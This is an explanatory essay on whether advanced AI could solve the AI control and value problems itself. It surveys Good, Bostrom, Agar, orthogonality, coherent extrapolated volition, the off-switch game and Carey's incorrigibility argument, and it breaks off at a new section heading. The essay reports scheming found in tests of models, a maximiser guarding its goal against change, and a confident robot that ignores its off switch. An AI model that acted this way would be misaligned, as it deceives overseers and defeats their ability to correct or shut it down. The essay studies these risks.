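# Whether advanced AI might solve the control and value problems itself, and why relying on luck is judged unsafe

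## The control problem, the value problem and the hope that AI will solve them

The control problem is how to make sure that an AI more capable than its makers does not act against them. The value problem is which values or goals an AI should have, and how to instill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both problems to a wide readership. It argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Nobody has yet shown a solution to either problem. Some people find this less alarming because they expect AI itself to solve both, but others think this reasoning is circular.

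### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A pocket calculator far exceeds an accountant, but only in arithmetic; a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in research, planning, persuasion and the design of other machines. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith excludes from the comparison tasks with no room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses. A system counts if it is vastly better than human experts across the board, even if greater intelligence is possible. There could therefore be weaker and stronger superintelligences, and the weaker might help with the stronger.

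Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what the people responsible for it intend. A taxi driver who takes the long way round to raise the fare knows the city and where his passenger wants to go, so he is competent, but his aim differs from hers. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, as quoted by the security professionals' body ASIS International, describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". Those groups often want different things, so a system can match the intentions of one group but not another, and alignment by itself does not settle whose intentions ought to count.

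Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, from September 2025, compares it to a stock trader who wants to earn as much as possible and can often earn more by breaking the law than by keeping it. If he hides the breach well, he looks to his employer like an honest trader with unusually good results. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found behaviour "consistent with scheming" in controlled tests of several leading models. This does not prove that any model has a settled hidden aim, but it means the idea is no longer purely speculative.

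The value problem has two parts, choosing the values and instilling them, and they can fail separately. In one example from Bostrom's book, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The failure there is in choosing, because the machine has the goal its makers intended to give it. Instilling fails when the makers choose good values but training gives the system some other goal. *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on the book, lists several ways to instil values. Programmers could write them in by hand, breed artificial agents and keep the ones with desirable values, reward a learning system for behaving well, or let it pick up values through experience, roughly as children seem to. They could also start it off with provisional values and replace these with the intended ones once it has concepts good enough to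 express them. One commenter there proposes a further step between choosing and instilling, in which the chosen values are written down formally. Another replies that some of the methods avoid this step by leaving it to the AI.

Someone who has instilled the right values in an AI still has to verify that it has them. Engineers make the same distinction between building and checking for ordinary systems. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate sections on defining a system's purpose, building the system and assessing whether it works as specified.

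### Good's proviso and Bostrom's sparrows

The hope for help from AI is about as old as the idea of a machine that designs better machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) predicted that people would set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that all the problems of science and technology would then pass to machines. He wrote that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. But he added that people had to "give them the aim of serving human beings", so the outcome would also depend on what people did first.

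Six years later, Good (1966) put both thoughts into a single sentence (the paper is from 1965, but some references give the later year). He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because it could do all further inventing itself. His condition was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

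James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations of the passage usually leave out Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. The whole dispute is about this condition. Barrat reads Good as doubting that people would know how to control the machine unless it explained how. But the machine would already have to be docile to explain this, so some control, or at least some good will on the machine's side, has to exist before the instructions arrive. People who expect AI to solve the control problem think this first degree of docility will be easy to get or will come by itself. Their opponents think getting it is most or all of the control problem. Good also didn't say how much docility would be enough, and the machine's explanation only helps if people have some reason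 to believe it.

Good himself became more pessimistic. His paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a biographical note he submitted for an award in 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He offered this as a remark, without an argument, and it concerns rivalry between states more than docility. The two are connected, though, because a country in a race has less time to find out whether its machine is docile enough.

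Bostrom's book has a fable about doing the work in the opposite order. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant to build their nests and defend them. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, suggests that they first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that they can work out how to tame the owl once they have it. Bostrom does not know how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle. In Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, he likewise argues that researchers must solve the control problem before anybody works out how to build a superintelligence, and should start at once because nobody knows how hard the problem is or how much time is left.

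The fable is worth little as evidence, and it is somewhat loaded, because everyone knows what owls do to sparrows, while the two sides disagree about what a superintelligence would aim to do. It does make the difference in timing clear, since Scronkfinkle wants a method of taming before there is an owl, while Good's machine explains the method after it has been built.

### The argument from ability, and what it leaves out

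The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, defends the other sparrows. He grants that nobody has solved the control problem. He holds that we nonetheless know where the solution will come from, namely progress in AI, and that any delay to that progress therefore delays the solution. His own version gives much of the work to human engineers, who learn on weak systems and have AI tools to assist them. In its boldest form the argument leaves the work to AI altogether:

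1. The control problem and the value problem are intellectual problems.
2. AI will surpass people at intellectual work.
3. Therefore AI will solve the control problem and the value problem.

The first premise is plausible for controlling AI and instilling values in it, which look like hard technical research. It is less plausible for choosing those values. A better reasoner can help if people disagree about what an AI should aim at because some of them have reasoned badly, but if they want different things, it is less clear that there is an answer to find. The second premise is close to true by definition if the AI is a superintelligence. But it doesn't establish timing, and the argument works only if AI becomes good at this research before it becomes dangerous.

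Even if both premises hold, it follows only that AI will be *able* to solve the problems, which is weaker than the conclusion. The AI must also be willing, meaning that it actually aims to give the help its makers ask for. Carlsmith puts great weight on getting superintelligent help with the safe design of the next generation of AI, but he defines the benefits of superintelligence as whatever good such systems could do "if they tried, and if you let them". His plan requires that some of these systems would choose to help, given the options they really have. A plan to use AI to solve alignment therefore depends on having AI that is already aligned to some degree.

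Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that making a superintelligence willing to act morally is a separate problem from making it understand morality. *Superintelligence 20* reproduces his reply to Bostrom, who imagines a superintelligence that is a master manipulator of people. Davis argues that such a machine would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and he finds it hard to see what the technical difficulty would be in getting it to follow that morality. He suggests that one could name some admirable people who are now dead and instruct the machine to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of.

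Davis argues persuasively that a system that has read everything may well understand human morality better than any programmer could specify it. That would remove a real obstacle, because instructions to the system could then use ordinary moral words. But his example of a manipulator, who uses an understanding of morality to manipulate people, suggests that such understanding does not ensure moral motivation. Similarly, the stock trader in OpenAI's example avoids getting caught because he knows the law well. Whether training can make a system adopt what people want as its own aim is an empirical question that the system's knowledge of what they want does not settle.

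The makers must also be able to tell whether the system is willing to help. If they ask an AI for a plan to control its successor, an aligned AI will give them its best attempt, while a scheming one will give them whatever they will accept. Both plans would be long and technical, and they might look the same to the makers, who asked for help because they could not write such a plan themselves.

None of this shows that AI would be unwilling to help. Agar rightly separates the claim that a superintelligence with hostile goals would be nearly impossible to stop from the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one, and he thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first. Similarly, the gap in the argument shows only that the ability to help does not guarantee help, and it leaves open how likely help is.

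Agar and Carlsmith also give reasons to think that fairly little alignment may be needed at the start. Agar expects early systems to be "clumsy agents", with much knowledge but little skill at carrying out plans. His example is Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as an answer but could not have planned a trip there. Engineers would notice when clumsy agents misbehaved and rewrite the code, and could keep doing so as the systems grew more skilful. Carlsmith denies that a helpful system must share human values completely. Limits on what it can do, and rules in its motivation such as one against lying, might be enough for safe and useful work.

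Bostrom's worry about timing is a reason not to count on AI to solve these problems. An unintelligent system may be unable to represent any value that people care about, and a superintelligent one may be able to resist having its values changed, so the problems have to be fixed between those two stages. The clumsiness Agar describes protects people early in that period but wears off as the systems become good enough to do the difficult research. Optimists and pessimists probably differ mainly over how long the useful middle period lasts and whether anyone would recognise its end.

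There are three hopes for filling the gap. AI might find the right values itself if its makers give it a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values (Bostrom calls this indirect normativity). Ordinary training might be enough to align AI systems without a special solution. Or AI might do the research, with each generation helping to align and assess the next, more capable one. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

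### Luck and reasoned confidence

Any of these might work, but that alone is not a good reason to rely on it. A good outcome is lucky if nobody had adequate grounds to expect it beforehand. If two lorries safely cross two old bridges, one that engineers had tested under a heavier load the month before and one that nobody had examined, only the second crossing is lucky. Confidence is reasoned if the evidence available beforehand supports it, though it can still turn out wrong, as when a tested bridge falls.

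Agar says he has good reason to be confident that the control problem will be solved. He compares it to extending the range of electric cars, where nobody can yet build next decade's battery but designers know roughly what to keep doing. He contrasts this with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, which no existing trend gives any hope of achieving. He admits that success is not guaranteed and that AI research raises the risk of extinction from zero to low. The battery comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the trend in batteries is in range itself, which anyone can measure by driving the car until it stops, while the strong trend in AI is in ability. Agar's expectation would also need a trend in AI's willingness to help, and a way to measure that willingness that a scheming system could not cheat.

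Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Success without dignity* that "luck could be enough" to avoid a takeover by AI. He puts the chance of avoiding one above 10 per cent even if the research fields that work on the danger hardly grow and produce no surprising insights, much as a mosquito net full of holes may still keep off malaria. He does not claim that people will be fine, and he sees the uncertain outcome as a reason for more effort, since every improvement helps the odds. One commenter replies that the inventors of revolutionary technologies, such as social media, have almost never shown much foresight about long-term effects, and that the starting estimate should be gloomier, but concedes that starting estimates are of limited use.

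Even if Karnofsky is right about the odds, a good outcome would still be luck, because reasons to think its chance is better than one in ten are not enough to expect it to happen.

A good outcome would not show whether it came from luck or skill. According to *Our work is low skill expression*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a strong poker professional has an edge over a merely competent player of about five per cent of the money wagered, and luck affects the results far more than skill does over fewer than about 100,000 hands. Building the first superintelligence is like playing a single hand. If it happens to be willing to help, its makers will do well by following its advice even with no means of checking it, but they would have followed a scheming machine's advice just as readily.

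## Whether AI could find the right values for itself

If an AI could work out for itself what is good, its makers would not have to settle the value problem beforehand. In the boldest version of this hope, a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and do it, whatever goal it started with, so its makers would not need to prepare anything. In a more modest version, the makers tell the AI to find out what is valuable and act on what it finds. This version has better prospects, but the makers still have to get several things right before the AI starts.

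### Whether intelligence brings good values with it

Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings have better insight into what is moral and a stronger motive to act on it, while David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anybody to act without a desire. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) applies this disagreement to AI. If Kant is right, and if engineers are building the kind of rationality he had in mind, a superintelligence should behave better than any human being, but on Hume's view it could know everything about right and wrong without being motivated to act on it.

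The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks the Kantian hope into three claims. Moral realism is the claim that an objectively true morality exists. Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term, is the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is. Moral internalism is the claim that any such agent who knows it will act on it. The hope depends on all three being true, and philosophers contest each of them. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

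The argument depends mainly on internalism. Suppose, to take his example, that the true morality is the Ten Commandments, and that an AI built to win at the board game Go discovers this. Realism and cognitivism allow for that discovery, but without internalism the AI may still care only about Go, just as OpenAI's stock trader knows the law and cares only about money.

One can fully accept moral truth and still reject internalism, as the reference site Arbital does. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the stock example of a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Such an AI follows whichever plan leads to the most paperclips. It can ignore a moral argument without making an error of fact or logic, and without disagreeing about what is right. Insisting that no *reasonable* mind would do this only redefines "reasonable",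 and the new definition might mislead developers into thinking that good behaviour comes by default.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known challenge to the Kantian hope. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that how clever a system is puts almost no limit on its final goals (the goals it pursues for their own sake), so a brilliant system and a dull one could in principle want the same thing. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The search for a good plan works the same way whatever the goal. A satellite navigator, for example, finds the quickest way to a bank equally well for a customer and for a robber. Bostrom therefore thinks that a superintelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

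He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire might override them. A very intelligent system might also never acquire those beliefs, or might have nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

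Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, which covers only skill at planning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man might still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Perhaps anyone who fully grasps the moral facts must act on them, but a superb planner could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them fully.

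This makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also limits what the thesis can show. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people treat a hostile superintelligence as likely because it is possible, and so overstate the danger. This criticism is fair. Bostrom himself notes that his thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal. But the possibility of a superintelligence with bad values is enough to refute the bold hope that intelligence would *guarantee* good ones. How often bad values would arise in practice depends on how AI systems get their goals in training.

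Häggström doubts that an AI that starts with a bad goal would think better of it. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to preserving ecosystems would still compare the two goals by the number of paperclips, because it hasn't switched yet, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. A discussion of the Humean view on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) gives the same reason for an agent to keep its desires, because if they change, its future self will not pursue its present goals.

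The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal like the paperclip maximiser's, an assumption the Kantian denies. The argument explains how a machine with a fixed goal would protect that goal, but it can't prove that superintelligences will have one.

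Even an agent that normally keeps its goals fixed can sometimes have reason to change them. In one of Häggström's stories, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return it offers 10^17 paperclips, a heap the size of a Swedish mountain. The maximiser accepts for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom mentions agents that change their goals so that others can trust them to keep a bargain, or to free the storage used by a part of a goal that will hardly ever matter. None of these reasons favours moral goals in particular, and the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems only because the stronger AI happens to demand it.

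### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object on different grounds to the usual argument for danger, which they reconstruct from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, like a human being's but greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, an ability to serve goals that somebody else has set. If so, the two premises can't be combined to show that AI is dangerous.

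Müller and Cannon describe general intelligence as including the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, but a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. To become dangerous, a Go program would similarly have to think beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They see no good reason why it would realise this but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

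Häggström rightly concedes that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since human beings are. He leaves open how often it would do so, but disputes where the reflection would lead. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. Similarly, whether the Go program concludes that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal, depends on what those words mean to it. If they mean fewer wins at Go, the statement is false, because the number of wins is among the things held equal. If they mean less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program can accept the statement and carry on as before. Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds only if accepting a moral statement also supplies a motive, which is internalism again.

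They accept that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, and reasonably say that anybody who relies on this possibility must argue for it. But they then ask whether a superintelligence without any motivation would be dangerous at all, which is a different question. A machine with the goal of winning at Go has plenty of motivation and lacks only moral motivation.

The best evidence for the view that AI could find the right values for itself is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, but the comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they have no clear view of what their final goals are, which also makes them easy for others to influence. They also start with sympathies and several competing goals, so reflection often means finding out which of the things they already care about matters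 most to them. An AI with equally mixed goals might revise them too, but the result would depend on the mixture it started with.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström a way to picture the cases between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. As an AI reflects, its goal moves through a space of possible goals and may settle somewhere. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but only on the true morality if the Tall Order does. There might instead be a moderate number of goals it can settle on, some good for people and some not. The makers would then have to start the AI within the range of goals that leads to a good one (its basin of attraction).

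Even if the Tall Order is true, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. If that view were true, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are a poor arrangement for this purpose. Müller and Cannon themselves think that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, although it might happen without harming anyone.

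Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it a probability above zero, so he thinks it lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He puts that risk at roughly 10 per cent over the next hundred years. Readers can accept his reasoning without accepting that figure. Three disputed claims in metaethics, plus a fourth about what the true morality demands, are poor grounds for building advanced AI and hoping it turns out well.

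### Aiming the AI at an inquiry

If knowing what is good doesn't by itself motivate an AI to do it, its makers can try to supply the motive. In an approach called indirect normativity, they give the AI the goal of acting on the answer to a question about what is valuable, and leave it to work out the answer. The AI then has the same kind of reason to find out what is valuable as a paperclip maximiser has to find metal. This avoids the weakest claim in the Kantian hope, that goodness moves every intelligent mind. But the makers now have to engineer the link between moral knowledge and motivation that internalism assumes, which means choosing the right goal and successfully instilling it.

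Simply writing down a list of values is not a solution, because every list so far has failed in some thought experiment. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years for a set of moral principles, then enforce them literally throughout the universe forever. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it could kill everybody painlessly. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it would probably find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which would also stop their desires from conflicting. Rules fail too, because two rules can clash, and even a single rule against harming people gives no guidance when every available action harms somebody.

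The worry that AI would take instructions literally, like a genie, has held up less well than the worry about its power. Large language models usually interpret vague instructions roughly as people intend, which supports Ernest Davis's view that a well-read machine could use ordinary moral words. Developers may therefore not need to define pleasure in terms of brain regions. But ordinary words get their meaning from ordinary cases, and give little guidance on, say, how many digital minds to create. A list of values that seems sensible now may also seem less sensible later. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence, which would then have to promote glorious deaths in battle.

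According to Arbital, the Greeks couldn't have escaped by telling the machine to do "what is right" either, because the machine needs a question whose answer it can compute. Arbital's everyday example is a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. Anyone who brings the lemonade has answered the question of what the friend would want if he knew what was in there.

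### Coherent extrapolated volition

The fullest version of this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his request without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that the first superintelligence should carry out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind.

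"Extrapolated" means that the AI predicts what people would wish under better conditions. They would know more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes. They would think faster, and so notice simpler ways to get what they want. They would also be more the people they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts others, but really because Fred hates him. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so the murder isn't part of his volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", because they change their minds in each other's company.

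"Coherent" means that the AI acts on these predictions only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky counts the strength and clarity of a wish as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

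The AI would use three measures to judge how much to trust a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when somebody has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he won't want the banana if he gets it and will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and it ranges from wishes he would agree with as soon as he heard them to wishes he would find incomprehensible. All three limit how far the AI may act on a prediction, and they limit positive projects more quickly than warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky would have the AI stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not fill present lives with cheesecake.

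The makers must specify by hand the procedure that turns facts about people into predictions of their wishes. Yudkowsky calls it "the dynamic" and acknowledges that its core is so far unspecified beyond being complicated. The name alone would also fit a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the waving of its leaves. A real one needs a way to model a person and a standard for which changes to the model count as improvements. Arbital points out that a sufficiently clever pattern of rotating spirals might change a mind without being an argument, so the makers need to tell valid persuasion from interference. They must also decide how much spread or muddle is too much.

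Yudkowsky expects the makers to teach coherent extrapolated volition to an AI that is already generally intelligent, rather than write it as an ordinary computer program. The procedure could then revise or replace itself. The makers would have less to get right by hand, but everything later would depend on the version that makes the first revisions. The proposal covers only part of the work he thinks necessary. He ranks choosing a good task for the AI as middling in difficulty. He thinks the hard part is designing a framework that keeps a goal fixed in a self-improving machine without automatically wiping out humanity, and the proposal doesn't supply one.

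Yudkowsky insists that the wishes of all humankind are the ones that count, and disagrees with readers who think the programmers should put their own philosophy into the machine. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he describes a superposition of the conclusions that the whole human species might reach on reflection. Animals and people who don't exist yet presumably count only as far as living people would, on reflection, want them to. Anyone who thinks animals have claims of their own will find this too narrow, whatever humankind turns out to want.

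If the procedure is slightly wrong, the outcome depends heavily on the kind of error. Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely", so the young AI stops guessing and calls a programmer or shuts itself down when the predictions become too chaotic. This is a good safeguard against errors that produce chaos, but it would not catch an error that produces a clear, confident and mistaken answer. People might not notice the mistake either, because Yudkowsky's account of distance implies that a correct answer could also seem incomprehensible to them. Giving greater weight to warnings would limit the damage, but would also mistakenly block some things worth having.

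It is also unclear whether there is much agreement to find. If two religious communities want the same hill for a temple, more knowledge may make one lose interest, or it may leave both as determined as before. Yudkowsky's procedure does little about such a conflict. This is prudent, but the superintelligence would leave much of the value problem unsolved where people disagree deeply.

### What is right, and what is merely allowed

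Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes two alternatives that define the AI's goal in terms of morality. In the first, called moral rightness, the makers tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to work out what that is. They no longer have to decide whose wishes count or how far to extrapolate them, because the AI would answer such questions as part of working out what is right. The AI would also do what is right even if humankind's extrapolated wishes turned out to be wicked.

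This approach depends on the makers connecting "morally right" to what they mean by it, and philosophers don't agree on what that is, or even on whether the words refer to anything. Arbital's theory is that when a person asks what is right, the answer is fixed by where that person's own thinking would lead with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. On this theory, telling an AI to do what is right means telling it to extrapolate somebody's thinking, so the makers again have to decide whose. If they connected the words to a neighbouring idea, such as what most people praise, the AI would carry out that idea just as diligently.

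Even a perfect connection to morality might be unwelcome. Under this proposal, people's wishes count only if morality requires it, and if hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, the result would be as deadly as under the Tall Order. For that case, Bostrom suggests a compromise that Häggström calls astonishing. A hundred billion galaxies, almost the entire accessible universe, would be used to produce pleasure, but people would keep a preserve the size of the Milky Way in which to flourish for billions of years.

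The second alternative, moral permissibility, builds such a compromise into the goal. Among the morally permissible actions, the AI takes the one that humankind's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer. People could therefore keep a galaxy for themselves if morality permitted it, but not if it required them to give up every kilogram of matter. Bostrom adds that the AI should shut down in a controlled way if the instruction turns out to have no clear meaning or if there are no moral truths.

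Following people's extrapolated wishes within moral limits is kinder to people than moral rightness, but the makers need a sound notion of permissibility as well as everything that coherent extrapolated volition requires. If the AI's idea of what is permissible is slightly too strict, it forbids harmless things that everybody wants, and if it is slightly too lax, the moral limit has no effect and the outcome is only as good as the extrapolated wishes. The shutdown helps if the AI notices that the instruction makes no sense, but not if it finds a clear meaning that nobody intended.

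### The Hail Mary

Bostrom (2014) suggests a last resort in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, in case all these proposals prove too difficult to carry out in time. The makers would give the AI a goal that makes it follow the lead of other superintelligences that alien civilisations may have built elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. If some of those have values close to human ones, the result could be much better than if the AI only made paperclips.

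In the first version, the AI copies whatever structures it believes alien superintelligences would build. It can't know these exactly, so it needs a measure of similarity. A crude physical measure could mislead it, because by that measure a large man is more similar to a cylinder of his own size and mass than to a small man. In another version, the AI asks what instructions the aliens would send if they received a message describing its situation. This version doesn't need a measure of similarity, but the makers still have to specify how the AI should recognise a superintelligence in its picture of the world and how it should reason about a message that nobody sends.

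The newest version works by trade. Bostrom gives the AI a "porous" value, a wish for something that it can't bring about alone but that others can supply using very few resources. For example, it might want every alien superintelligence to make a "cookie", a particular small data file. The aliens predict this and make the file, and in return the AI gives some weight to their wishes. Philosophers call this acausal trade because the two sides never contact each other, and each acts on its prediction of what the other would do in return.

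The makers could mix this into whatever main goal they attempt. Let U₁ measure success at the main goal, and let U₂, between 0 and 1, be the share of alien superintelligences that make the file. Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI maximises

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

as long as U₁ is not negative, where γ sets how much the file matters. Suppose that the main goal goes wrong and the AI wants paperclips, that it controls 10^11 galaxies' worth of material, and that γ is 0.1. Raising U₂ by one percentage point multiplies the total by 1.001. For this the AI would give up a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10^8. (Bostrom puts the figure at 10^9, which doesn't follow from his formula if paperclips rise in proportion to galaxies.) He then supposes that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of the gain, that only 1 per cent of them have any friendly values, and that those values make up only 1 per cent of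 their decisions. People would still end up with about a hundred galaxies, or a thousand by his figure.

The calculation shows how little weight on human interests might be enough when resources are enormous. But nobody can estimate the inputs, and the scheme depends on trade between parties that never meet. Human wishes count only as far as distant strangers favour them. Errors in the details can also do harm. If the AI counts the share of all superintelligences that make the file, an alien AI can gain influence by copying itself, and if it counts only those that arose independently, an alien AI can gain influence by preventing others from arising. Bostrom looks for filters against such incentives and for ways to pick out the friendlier aliens, but nobody knows how to program the filter this would need, "an AI with human-friendly values".

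The Hail Mary proposal also works only if some civilisation has solved the value problem without help or has been lucky. If every civilisation relied on this approach, none would have a solution for the others to use.

### Learning what people want, and the off switch

A machine might never need a finished answer about which values are right if it stayed unsure about what people want and let them correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalized this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it intends and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

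U is the action's value to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it expects the average value, E[U]. If it waits, and the human knows what he wants, he permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than E[U] or 0, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0.

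Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore has its own reason to let the human control the switch, so nobody has to program obedience as a separate rule or list human values correctly. This is an improvement over proposals that extrapolate the wishes of a whole species, because the human corrects one action at a time. But the game includes only one person's wishes, so it doesn't cover what to do when several people disagree.

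The result depends on the human judging well. If he makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 14p. That is better than switching off as long as he errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. But this margin for error shrinks as the robot learns. Once it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. Deferring to a judge who errs one time in twenty is worth only about 9.4, so the robot expects to do better by ignoring him. Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge.

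A robot that is certain about what people want does no harm if it is right, but Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worries about one that is certain and wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind such games, in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with that person.) He shows that if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of human preferences, the robot can lose its reason to obey the off switch. Suppose an action is really worth −20 because it destroys something people treasure, but the programmers left that thing out of the model. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can't take this as evidence that something treasured is at stake, because its model contains no such thing. It concludes instead that the human is making a mistake.

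Deference fails here just when people need it most, even though the robot is trying to help. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even if the robot's model of what people might want is wrong, as long as some weaker assumption holds, for instance that one small, carefully checked part of the system is correct. His objection also applies to the larger proposals, because an AI that is supposed to call a programmer when it becomes too unsure must be considering the right possibilities in the first place.

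Something like both ideas now appears in the instructions for a commercial AI. In January 2026 the company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and character it wants training to produce. In it, Anthropic uses moral words in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them, instead of defining goodness. It also asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence over several views. This is close to indirect normativity in plain English. It is possible only because Claude can read, and it leaves unspecified most of what Yudkowsky tried to spell out.

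Anthropic limits this inquiry, however. It currently asks Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgement, and it sets a few absolute prohibitions that no argument should override. It also asks Claude to treat a serious conflict between its moral conclusions and norms that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Anthropic says this is because training is imperfect and may give a model mistaken values without the model knowing it. Claude is therefore meant to accept correction even when it feels sure, which is closer to Carey's advice than to the off-switch game. But Anthropic has to instil the priority on oversight through the same imperfect training as Claude's other values.

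## Whether ordinary training would produce safe systems anyway

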